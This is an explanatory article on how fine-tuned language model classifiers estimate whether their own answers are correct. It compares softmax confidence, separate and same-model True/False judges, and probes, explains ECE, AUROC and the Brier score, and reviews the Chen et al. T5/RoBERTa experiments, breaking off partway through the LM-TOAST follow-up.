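# Training a language model to predict whether its own classification is correct

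## Three ways to get a confidence score from a classifier

A text classifier assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It may mark a product review as good, bad or neutral, or an email as spam. Many classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict missing words by training on a very large collection of text. Developers then train the network further on labelled examples of their own task. The finished classifier returns a label for every input, even when that label is wrong, so users also want a confidence score, which is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the label is right.

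Developers can take a confidence score from the classifier's output probabilities, which it already computes. They can also train a model to predict, from the input and the classifier's answer, whether that answer is right. This is the correctness task (some papers call it the calibration task), and the original classification is the main task. Developers can train a separate model for the correctness task or train the classifier to do both tasks.

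A confidence score lets people treat some answers differently from others. The simplest use is abstention. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a score and a threshold. It returns a label only when the score reaches the threshold. A person or another system then has to handle the remaining inputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write that control should pass to a doctor when a diagnosis network has low confidence. A company that runs a small, cheap model can send hard inputs to a larger one and pay the higher price only for those. All of these arrangements fail when a wrong answer gets a high confidence score, because it goes through unchecked.

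### Classification as filling in a blank

A language model predicts words, so a developer who wants labels from it has to turn the labels into words. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, use a template and a verbalizer. The template, which they call a pattern, turns the input into a prompt with one blank. The verbalizer lists the words allowed in the blank and assigns one to each class. For sentiment, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, put "It was ___." in front of the review and allowed the words "bad", "good" and "neutral".

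Suppose the prompt is "It was ___. Tastes fine, I suppose, for the price", where the second sentence is an invented review. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary at the blank, and the classifier keeps only the scores of the three verbalizer words. Suppose these are 2.0 for "good", 1.0 for "neutral" and −0.5 for "bad". The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.61, and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, so the classifier answers "good". Suppose the person who labelled this review chose "neutral", so the answer is wrong.

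Training raises the probability of the right word by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. The template's wording helps because the network has already learned something about what "It was good" means before training on labelled reviews. With ten labelled examples from a dataset of restaurant reviews rated on a five-star scale, Schick and Schütze's full method reached 52.9% accuracy, against 21.1% for ordinary training, although part of that gain came from unlabelled reviews and from combining several templates. The format is useful for the correctness task because it fits any question with a one-word answer, including whether an earlier answer was right.

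### Three scores for one review

The softmax confidence is the probability of the label that the classifier chose, here 0.69. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as the baseline that any other method of catching mistakes should beat. It needs no further training and no second run of the network. Its weakness is overconfidence, which Guo and colleagues trace partly to how networks are trained. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. The confidence can also be high when no label is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

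A separate judge is another model that takes the review and the predicted label as input. In Chen and colleagues' wording, its prompt would be: "Sentence: Tastes fine, I suppose, for the price. The predicted sentiment is good. Is the prediction True or False? It's ___." The verbalizer now has two words, "True" and "False", and the softmax runs over their scores to give the probability of "True", which is the confidence. In this example, the confidence might be 0.40.

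A same-model judge gets the same prompt, but the network that fills the blank is the one that originally answered "good". Suppose it gives "True" a probability of 0.35. This probability is usually called P(True), which *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) traces to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. The same weights do both tasks, and only the prompt determines which one the network performs.

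A model might predict whether its own answers are correct better than a separate model could, because the weights that produced a mistake may also hold information about how unreliable the answer was. But both models receive the earlier answer as a word in a prompt, and the set-up doesn't provide either with the intermediate steps that led to it. Only experiments can show whether using the same model helps, and Chen and colleagues ran an early one with the language models T5 and RoBERTa.

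### What a judge learns from

Both kinds of judge need examples of right and wrong answers. The correctness dataset supplies them as triples of an input, the main-task model's answer, and a 1 if that answer was right or a 0 if it was wrong. The invented review would enter as (the text of the review, "good", 0). The third element can change when the model does, even if the review and its true label stay the same.

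To build their triples, Chen and colleagues trained the model on the main task, then ran it on held-out labelled examples and compared its answers with the labels. Held-out examples matter because a network gets almost everything right on its own training data, so a judge trained on that data would have hardly any mistakes to learn from. Holding out these examples leaves fewer for training the model on the main task.

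They also discarded some of the triples to balance the labels. This keeps the judge from learning to answer "True" every time, but it distorts the judge's probabilities. For example, suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time, and one of its answers has features that are equally common among right and wrong answers. A judge trained on the balanced dataset should give that answer a probability of 0.5, even though 90% of such answers would be right in ordinary use.

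A probe is a judge that needs no prompt. It is a small classifier whose input is the language model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Probes are often linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's, so it takes little compute. A probe also has direct access to the model's internal state, which a judge working from text lacks. A survey by Geng and colleagues reports that several groups have found that probes can separate right from wrong answers. Certain middle layers work best, though the best layers differ from model to model. The survey also reports that probes can fail on sentences with kinds of negation absent from their training data.

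### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score should be calibrated and should discriminate between right and wrong answers, though a score can have either property without the other. A score is calibrated if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) gives the example that out of 100 predictions with a probability of 0.7, the model should get 70 right. A score discriminates if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. The table shows ten invented predictions, seven right and three wrong, with two different confidence scores.

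| Prediction | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Score A ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a threshold between 0.93 and 0.94 would separate all three mistakes from the right answers. It is poorly calibrated, though, because it averages 0.95 when only 70% of the answers are right. Score B is perfectly calibrated, since four of the five predictions at 0.80 are right, as are three of the five at 0.60. But no threshold on B separates the mistakes from the right answers.

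Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the failure of A. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages these differences with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

With ten bins of equal width, all of A's scores fall into the top bin, and its ECE is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. B's ECE is 0. These values depend on the bins. If every distinct score had its own bin, A's ECE would rise to 0.30 with no change in the predictions. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, Desai and Durrett used 10, and Chen and colleagues used 100 with equal numbers of predictions in each, so ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare. ECE can also be low when the scores carry no information about individual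 answers. For example, it would be 0 if all ten predictions had a score of 0.70.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A orders all 21 correctly, for an AUROC of 100%. B gets 13 of the 21, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 62%. Guessing would give 50%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that AUROC does not account for how often the classifier is right. A weak classifier whose mistakes are easy to spot can have a higher AUROC than a strong one whose few mistakes are subtle.

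The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. A scores 0.255 and B scores 0.200. A constant confidence of 0.70 would score 0.210, so A does worse than a score with no information in it, despite its perfect ranking, because each of its three confident mistakes costs about 0.85 before averaging. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a standard way to take the Brier score apart:

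Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups of predictions with different confidence, so it is higher when the score better separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the classifier's accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For B, the sum is 0 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.20. Some papers compute a different Brier score over the probabilities of all the classes, which ranges from 0 to 2.

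The confidence gap, the simplest of the four measures, is mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones. Chen and colleagues report two separate figures, the average confidence on wrong answers and the average shortfall from 1 on right answers. The gap is 1 minus their sum. The separate figures show which kind of error a method reduces and whether it increases the other kind. The gap is a rough guide to ranking. It is almost the same for A (0.04) and B (0.05), although A ranks perfectly and B ranks only a little better than chance.

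Real classifiers can resemble A. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and it misclassified 11.9% of the test reviews. Its average softmax confidence on those errors was 74%, far too high for answers that are all wrong. Yet the same confidence score had an AUROC of 82%.

### Repairs to the numbers, and what they leave alone

Label smoothing changes the target probabilities used during training. Normally the target gives the right class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves a small share to the other classes, so with three classes [1, 0, 0] might become [0.9, 0.05, 0.05], and training no longer pushes the network towards complete certainty. This can improve or worsen calibration. Desai and Durrett trained RoBERTa to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. On a harder dataset from a different source,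 label smoothing cut the ECE from 11.9% to 2.1%. On test data from the same source as the training data, it raised the ECE from 1.8% to 8.8%.

After training, temperature scaling divides all of the classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, the invented review's 0.69 for "good" falls to 0.53. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is a single best value as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on that data. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes within each example, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. In Desai and Durrett's tests on data from the training source, temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE from around 2% to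 below 1% on all three tasks.

With two classes, however, temperature scaling cannot change the AUROC, which depends only on how the examples are ranked by confidence. Let Δ be the score of the chosen class minus the score of the other class. The softmax confidence is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/T)), which increases with Δ for any positive temperature T. Changing T therefore changes the confidence scores but not their order.

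With three or more classes, the order can change because the confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two inputs, one with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and the other with 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order flips. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to have a small overall effect.

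The two-class result applies to every judge that answers "True" or "False", even when the main task has many classes. Temperature scaling can make such a judge's probabilities more or less extreme without making it better at finding mistakes. It also cannot undo the distortion from a balanced correctness dataset, because a probability of 0.5 comes from equal scores, which stay equal after division by the temperature. Platt scaling, an older method that also adds a constant to the score, can move that 0.5 up to 0.9. It doesn't change the ranking either, as long as it multiplies the score by a positive number.

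Some calibration methods make confidence scores worse at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, which lowered the ECE on most of the datasets that Guo and colleagues tried. But it also gives many predictions the same score, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that it reduced AUROC.

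To catch more mistakes, a developer needs a score that ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably. Rabanser and Papernot compared several scores on three image classifiers. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the distance from a perfect ordering, while averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. They also recommend models that learn to predict correctness from the network's internal features, as a probe does. A judge that works from the text may also help, because it can use details of the input that are lost in the softmax confidence. How much it can gain depends on the classifier. Where no trained predictor of mistakes beats the softmax confidence, Rabanser and Papernot take the existing ranking to be close to the best available.

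## The T5 and RoBERTa comparison of same-model and separate judges

In a study first posted in October 2022, Chen and colleagues tracked softmax confidence while T5 and RoBERTa learned to classify text, and found that confidence rose on wrong answers as well as right ones. They then trained five kinds of judge to see whether a learned confidence score would do better. Three were same-model judges and two were separate networks, so the study also tests whether a model can judge its own answers better than another model can.

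### Rising confidence on wrong answers

T5 turns one piece of text into another, and RoBERTa fills in missing words. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the "base" size of each to classify film reviews by sentiment, pairs of sentences by their logical relation, news articles by topic, and Yahoo questions by topic. They varied the number of training examples, training steps and trainable weights, as well as the size of the model. They also compared pretrained models with models that started from random weights.

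Early in training, accuracy and confidence both rise, and the ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. Accuracy then levels off while confidence keeps rising, so the ECE grows. Average confidence on wrong answers increases throughout training. This pattern fits Guo and colleagues' explanation of overconfidence.

Larger models and pretrained models also had higher confidence on their wrong answers. This seems to contradict earlier reports that size and pretraining improve calibration. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. The earlier result on size came from BIG-bench, whose tasks were so hard that larger models were still gaining a lot of accuracy, and their confidence had not yet exceeded it. Once accuracy stops improving, increasing model size raises only confidence. The earlier work also didn't measure confidence on wrong answers separately.

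A low ECE can hide overconfidence on wrong answers. Desai and Durrett had concluded from ECE that pretrained models are well calibrated on data from the training source. The T5 classifier for Amazon food reviews would also count as well calibrated by this measure, with an ECE of only 4.9%. It was right 91.0% of the time, and its average confidence was 95.7%. But its average confidence on wrong answers was 82%. These answers had little effect on the ECE because they made up only 9% of the total.

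The overconfidence seems to come from fine-tuning, not from the pretrained model. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that RoBERTa is well calibrated at its original task of predicting missing words. Newer models have the same problem. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (2026), Estienne, Vera and colleagues fine-tuned recent generative models with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The models' decisions improved greatly, but overfitting still made their probabilities worse than they could have been.

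### Five ways to train a judge

All five judges learn from the correctness triples described earlier. Chen and colleagues took the held-out examples from the validation set, a separate collection of labelled examples that developers normally use to tune settings.

Balancing the triples so that right and wrong answers are equally common discards most of the validation set, because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes. For Amazon, the training set had 24,000 reviews and the validation set had 78,741. If the classifier was wrong on 9% of the validation reviews, as it was on the test reviews, it made about 7,100 mistakes, enough for about 14,000 balanced triples. The same calculation gives about 5,300 triples for MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and about 3,300 for Civil Comments, where it labels online comments as toxic or benign.

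Two of the methods train a separate network and leave the classifier unchanged, so they cannot affect its accuracy. Chen and colleagues mark these with an E, for "extrinsic". E-MLP is a probe that uses a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, and follows earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues. E-T5 is a second T5 that answers the True-or-False prompt.

The other three methods, marked with an I for "intrinsic", train the classifier itself to fill in the same True-or-False prompt. They differ in when the correctness examples arrive:

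- I-Vanilla trains the model on the main task until that training is finished, then continues on the correctness triples alone. It adapts a method that Lin and colleagues had used to make GPT-3 express its uncertainty in words.
- I-Iter alternates between the two tasks.
- I-Simul trains on both tasks at once. This is easy with T5, because both tasks have the same form, in which text goes in and a word comes out.

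The same-model judges may not learn entirely from their own answers. The triples contain the answers of a classifier trained only on the main task. I-Vanilla then changes that classifier's weights, and I-Iter and I-Simul produce a model with a different training history, so the resulting model may classify some reviews differently from the original classifier. This puts the same-model judges at a small disadvantage in any test of self-knowledge.

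### Results on Amazon reviews

The table gives the T5 results on Amazon test reviews, in percent, with the confidence gap in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.0 | 97.0 | 82.1 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.0 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 19.1 | 1.4 |
| Label smoothing | 91.3 | 86.9 | 74.1 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
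| E-MLP | 91.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| E-T5 | 91.0 | 77.0 | 3.4 | 73.6 | 20.7 |
| I-Vanilla | 89.1 | 78.2 | 2.9 | 75.3 | 19.1 |
| I-Iter | 92.2 | 78.3 | 5.6 | 72.8 | 19.5 |
| I-Simul | 91.9 | 77.6 | 5.1 | 72.5 | 20.2 |

The four judges that read text cut average confidence on wrong answers from 82% to between 3% and 6%. They also lower confidence on right answers, from 97% to about 78%, and since most answers are right, the ECE rises from about 5% to about 20%. On Amazon, nearly all of E-T5's calibration error is underconfidence. Its average confidence is 70.4%, which is 20.6 points below the classifier's accuracy, and this gap is almost exactly equal to its ECE.

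Temperature scaling and label smoothing lower confidence on right and wrong answers by more similar amounts. Chen and colleagues also tried training on slightly altered copies of the reviews and combining several classifiers, but neither changed confidence on wrong answers much.

Suppose E-T5 gave every answer a score very close to 0 or 1. Out of 1,000 Amazon reviews, the classifier gets 910 right and 90 wrong. To match the averages in the table, the judge would have to accept about 700 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. It would reject about 210 right answers and 87 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 99.6% would be right, which is useful to anyone who wants to avoid mistakes. But 71% of the rejected answers would also be right, so a score near 0 would be far below the actual probability that an answer is right.

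These figures don't establish that E-T5 finds mistakes better than the softmax confidence does. Chen and colleagues report no AUROC, but the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers puts a lower limit on it. The scores of a right answer and a wrong one can differ by at most 1, so for the difference to average 0.736, the right answer must score higher in at least 73.6% of random pairs. That percentage is the lower limit on E-T5's AUROC. With a gap of 15 points, the softmax confidence could have an AUROC anywhere from 15% to 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier was also overconfident on its errors, but its confidence still ranked answers fairly well.

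E-MLP's average confidence is 91.3% whether the classifier is right or wrong. Its ECE is still much lower than the other judges' because 91.3% is close to the classifier's accuracy. With a smaller correctness dataset, its ECE was only 1.7%, though its average confidence was again the same for right and wrong answers. Estienne and colleagues avoid ECE as a main measure for this kind of reason. They use cross-entropy on test data, which penalizes scores that are badly calibrated or fail to separate the classes.

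Chen and colleagues attribute E-MLP's failure mainly to the judge's small size, though something else may have gone wrong too. A judge that learns nothing from balanced data should settle near 50%, the share of right answers in its training set, but E-MLP settled near 91%. Other groups have found that probes can separate right from wrong answers, so E-MLP's result is weak evidence against probes in general.

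### What sequential training does to the main task

I-Vanilla has the largest gap on Amazon, but its accuracy falls from 91.0% to 89.1%. On Civil Comments, its accuracy falls from 86.1% to 75.3%. After main-task training ends, the loss no longer penalizes changes that make the model worse at labelling comments. The correctness task uses the same weights, so training on it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

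I-Vanilla training also lowers accuracy on data that the model never trained on. The Amazon classifier's accuracy on a set of tweets fell from 55.0% to 42.5% after this training. I-Iter and I-Simul avoid most of this loss by keeping main-task examples in the training. On Civil Comments they reached 86.6% and 87.1%, slightly above the ordinary classifier.

Forgetting can make the calibration figures look better. On Civil Comments, I-Vanilla had the lowest ECE of the four text-reading judges, at 11.9%, against 19.9% for E-T5. Its average confidence was also the lowest of the four, and its ECE was low because the classifier's accuracy had dropped towards that confidence. A developer comparing only ECE would therefore pick the method that had made the classifier less accurate.

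### Sentence pairs and unfamiliar data

The judges did less well on MNLI, where average confidence on wrong answers fell from 84% with softmax to 46% with E-T5 and 36% with I-Simul. Civil Comments probably supplied fewer correctness examples, yet wrong answers there got an average confidence of only 1% from E-T5 and 2% from I-Simul, so the number of examples doesn't explain the weaker result on MNLI. Perhaps mistakes about how two sentences relate are harder to recognize from the text than mistakes about sentiment or toxicity.

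Chen and colleagues also tested each classifier and its judges on two datasets from other sources. They tested the Amazon models on film reviews (SST-5) and tweets (SemEval), and the Civil Comments models on posts from a white nationalist forum (Hate Speech) and tweets from extremist groups (Implicit Hate). They tested the MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose simple shortcuts, and ANLI, which people wrote to fool existing models. The table shows the confidence gaps in percentage points and the ordinary classifier's accuracy.

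| Training data | Test data | Accuracy (%) | Softmax gap | E-T5 gap | I-Iter gap | I-Simul gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon | 91.0 | 15.0 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 72.5 |
| Amazon | SST-5 | 69.7 | 16.0 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| Amazon | SemEval | 55.0 | 12.5 | 31.1 | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| Civil Comments | Civil Comments | 86.1 | 14.0 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| Civil Comments | Hate Speech | 75.5 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
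| Civil Comments | Implicit Hate | 60.6 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 86.5 | 12.4 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 47.2 |
| MNLI | HANS | 55.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| MNLI | ANLI | 31.3 | −2.6 | −11.0 | −8.5 | −10.2 |

The judges lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar data. On film reviews, E-T5's gap is only about 7 points wider than the softmax confidence's. On ANLI, all the scores in the table have negative gaps, meaning they give wrong answers more confidence than right ones, and the judges' gaps are more negative than the softmax confidence's.

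Chen and colleagues view the judges more favourably, noting that their average confidence drops along with accuracy when the data change. E-T5's average falls from 70% on Amazon reviews to 35% on film reviews and 28% on tweets, while the softmax average only falls from 96% to 83% and 77%. The drop is a useful warning that the data have changed, but much of it affects right answers as well. On film reviews, the classifier's right answers received an average confidence of 42%. E-T5's ECE there was 39%, compared with 14% for softmax confidence and 5% after temperature scaling.

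Judges can also become too confident when the new data are easier. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained the models on DynaSent, a difficult sentiment dataset, and tested them on Amazon reviews. Accuracy rose from 78% to 87%, but E-T5's average confidence on wrong answers also rose, from 42% to 71%. When E-T5 learned from the Amazon classifier's own mistakes, its average confidence on wrong answers for Amazon reviews was 3%. Low confidence on wrong answers therefore depends heavily on having correctness examples from the same source as the test data.

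A test with meaningless input had mixed results. Chen and colleagues gave a T5 film-review classifier strings of random words. Average softmax confidence was 84%, while the average from the judge, E-T5, was 64%. But E-T5's average on real film reviews was lower still, at 56%. For a classifier of Yahoo topics, E-T5's average confidence fell, as it should, from 60% on real questions to 23% on random words.

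### Whether the judge needs to be the same model

In the main T5 experiments, E-T5 does about as well as I-Iter and I-Simul. Its gap is slightly wider than theirs on Amazon and slightly narrower on Civil Comments. On MNLI, I-Simul is 8 points ahead of E-T5 but I-Iter is 2 points behind it, so the training schedule matters more there than whether the judge is the classifier itself.

RoBERTa's results on DynaSent were similar. Average confidence on wrong answers was 88% with softmax, 34% with E-T5 and 36% with I-Simul, and the gaps were 8, 39 and 37 points. When Chen and colleagues applied these judges to the easier Amazon reviews, I-Simul's gap was 42 points and E-T5's was 35.

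Chen and colleagues conclude that the method works because the judge trains on examples of right and wrong answers, not because of "the PLMs' self-checking process" (PLM stands for pretrained language model). Lin and colleagues had shown that a model can learn to state its own uncertainty. If a separate model can learn to state the first model's uncertainty equally well, the first model's ability to do so doesn't show that it has special knowledge of itself.

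The results support this conclusion for judges that read text. A separate T5 judge can find many mistakes without knowing anything about how the classifier works. It can label the review itself and check whether its label matches the classifier's. It can also learn that one label is wrong more often than the others.

However, the experiment was unlikely to detect self-knowledge, because a same-model judge receives its earlier answer only as a word in the prompt. Only the E-MLP judge received the classifier's activations directly, and it learned almost nothing. The study therefore does not show whether a better-trained probe would beat a separate judge. Later studies tested self-knowledge more directly, with larger models.

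### Correcting for balanced training data

Part of the judges' underconfidence comes from the balanced correctness dataset. A judge that learned nothing from it would give every answer a score of 0.5. On Amazon, this would lower the average confidence on wrong answers from 82% to 50% but raise the ECE to 41%. So part of the reported drop in confidence on wrong answers requires no skill at finding mistakes.

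A standard formula can undo the effect of balancing. Suppose that a certain kind of input and answer makes up a fraction f₁ of the classifier's right answers and a fraction f₀ of its wrong answers. The balanced dataset contains right and wrong answers in equal numbers, so the ideal judge would give these cases the score

s = f₁ ÷ (f₁ + f₀)

In ordinary use, a share π of the classifier's answers are right. (Here π is the classifier's accuracy and has nothing to do with circles.) The true probability that one of these answers is right is therefore

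p = πf₁ ÷ (πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀)

The equation for s can be rearranged to f₁ ÷ f₀ = s ÷ (1 − s). Substituting this ratio into the equation for p removes f₁ and f₀:

p = sπ ÷ (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, so an answer that seemed very likely to be wrong has an even chance of being right.

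Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a version for any proportion in the training data and gives the balanced case as an example. The proof assumes that the proportion changes but the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Discarding right answers at random meets that condition, but moving from food reviews to tweets generally changes the mix, and the developer may not know the classifier's accuracy on the tweets either.

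*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) compared corrected and uncorrected decision trees on 26 datasets after balancing the training data. The correction reduced the error rate by a relative 10.6% and made results worse on only one dataset.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) explains that changing the class proportions adds the same constant to every example's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The formula subtracts that constant, so it changes the scores but not the ranking of answers.

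Balancing can also do harm by leaving too little data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained models made of many decision trees on five datasets, with and without discarding examples from the larger class. Discarding raised the average ECE from 5.2% to 18.6%, while AUROC fell only from 85.0% to 83.9%. In the worst case, a dataset with 70 examples of one class for every example of the other, discarding left only about 50 training examples and raised the ECE from 0.8% to 39.5%. A control experiment indicated that most of that increase came from the tiny training set. The judges of Chen and colleagues probably had thousands of triples, so the shift in proportions is the more likely problem for them.

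Chen and colleagues did not apply the correction, so their published ECE values for the judges are higher than they needed to be. It is hard to tell from averages how much the correction would have lowered them, but the averages do suggest that balancing is not the only cause of the error. If a judge is calibrated on balanced data, its average score on that data must be 0.5, so its average scores on right and wrong answers must add up to 1. E-T5's two averages add up to 0.80 on Amazon and 1.30 on MNLI, so even on balanced test sets it would be underconfident on Amazon and overconfident on MNLI.

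The correction also raises scores near 0 only slightly. At 90% accuracy, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.08. If many right answers received scores that low, as in the illustration with 1,000 reviews, most of the calibration error would remain. Platt scaling would work better then, because it can make the scores less extreme as well as shift them. The developer would have to fit it on held-out examples with the natural mix of right and wrong answers. Liu recommends recalibrating after any such resampling when people will base decisions on the probabilities.

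### More correctness data and larger models

Chen and colleagues repeated the T5 experiment on Amazon with small, middle and large correctness datasets. The tables above show results for the large one. Going from the small dataset to the middle one reduced E-T5's average confidence on wrong answers from 39% to 5% and widened its gap from 32 to 73 points. Going from middle to large widened the gap by less than a point.

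I-Simul did better than the others when correctness data were scarce. With the small dataset, its gap was 52 points, against 32 for E-T5, 32 for I-Vanilla and 31 for I-Iter. It also beat E-T5 on film reviews and tweets. This partly conflicts with the conclusion that the two kinds of judge are equal. But I-Vanilla and I-Iter are also same-model judges and had no such advantage, so the benefit may come from learning both tasks at once. By the middle dataset, I-Simul's lead over E-T5 was gone.

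Model size had a weaker effect than data. Chen and colleagues compared the small, base and large versions of T5, using the middle correctness dataset. On Amazon, E-T5's average confidence on wrong answers fell with size from 7% to 5% to 3%, and the gap between its confidence on right and wrong answers grew from 69 to 73 to 74 points. Its confidence on right answers was about 76%, 78% and 76%, although Chen and colleagues write that this improves consistently with size.

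Alternating training also made the larger model too confident in its wrong answers. With T5-large, I-Iter's average confidence on wrong answers was 49%, up from 5% with T5-base. On tweets it was 80%, close to the 87% it gave to right answers. I-Simul stayed at 5% on wrong Amazon answers, and its classification accuracy was 93.3%, the highest of any method. Sequential training was especially harmful to T5-small. I-Vanilla's accuracy on Amazon was 81.6%, against 87.7% for the ordinary classifier. On film reviews its average confidence was only 4%, although 55% of its answers were right.

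### The extra labelled examples

The comparison with softmax confidence is unequal because the judges had access to more labelled data. For Amazon, the ordinary classifier trained on 24,000 labelled reviews, and Chen and colleagues needed labels for up to 78,741 more to make the correctness dataset. The judges trained on only some of these after balancing, but finding the mistakes required checking answers against labels across the validation set. Temperature scaling also uses held-out labels, but only to choose a single number.

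The extra examples contain information about the main task. A triple that marks "good" as the right answer for a review also gives the review's true label. With only two classes, so does a triple that marks an answer as wrong. This may be why I-Simul and I-Iter classified Amazon reviews slightly more accurately than the ordinary classifier. It is also another possible explanation for E-T5's success, since the judge may have learned more about sentiment from the new reviews and used that knowledge to recheck the classifier's labels.

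A fairer test would give every method the same labelled examples. The softmax baseline could train on the training and validation sets together, which for Amazon would mean more than 100,000 reviews. Another control could train a second T5 on ordinary sentiment labels from the validation set and use its probability for the classifier's answer as the confidence score. If that worked as well as E-T5, the gain would come from using a second model trained on additional data, and correctness labels would be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues ran neither comparison, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the correctness task and how much from the additional labels.

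Holding out labelled examples to train the judge is hardest for developers who have few of them. Estienne and colleagues studied this trade-off for a simpler calibration step that only adjusts the classifier's scores. Fitting the adjustment on the same examples used for fine-tuning gave no improvement over fine-tuning alone. A three-stage training procedure did better than dividing the examples between the two steps. A judge has far more to learn than a score adjustment does, so it probably needs more held-out examples.

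Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume a large held-out set. This may not be a problem for a company with tens of thousands of spare labelled reviews, but a developer with only a few hundred labels in total would have to take the judge's examples from the classifier's own training set. Some of the same researchers addressed this in a follow-up, where they train both tasks from a single training set.

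## LM-TOAST: learning both tasks from one training set

*Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators* (Chen, Wang and Ji, 2023) follows up on the earlier study by Chen, Yuan and colleagues. Its method, LM-TOAST, trains T5 to predict whether its own classifications are correct, using correctness examples taken from the classifier's training set. Chen, Wang and Ji tested it on the same nine datasets as the earlier study. Because LM-TOAST and the ordinary classifier learn from the same labelled examples, the comparison with softmax confidence is much fairer than in that study.

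Chen, Wang and Ji give two reasons for not training a judge on the validation set. The set is often too small. Developers also use it to choose training settings, and a judge trained on it will score better on it than on new data.

### Finding mistakes in the training data

If the Amazon classifier labelled its own 24,000 training reviews and got 99% of them right, a judge would have only 240 wrong answers to learn from. Many of those might be odd cases, such as reviews with the wrong label in the dataset, that differ from the mistakes the classifier makes on new reviews.

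LM-TOAST gets around this by having models label only examples that they have not seen:

1. Split the training set into two halves.
2. Train one model on the first half and use it to label the second half. Train another model on the second half and use it to label the first. Comparing the answers with the true labels gives a correctness triple for every training example.
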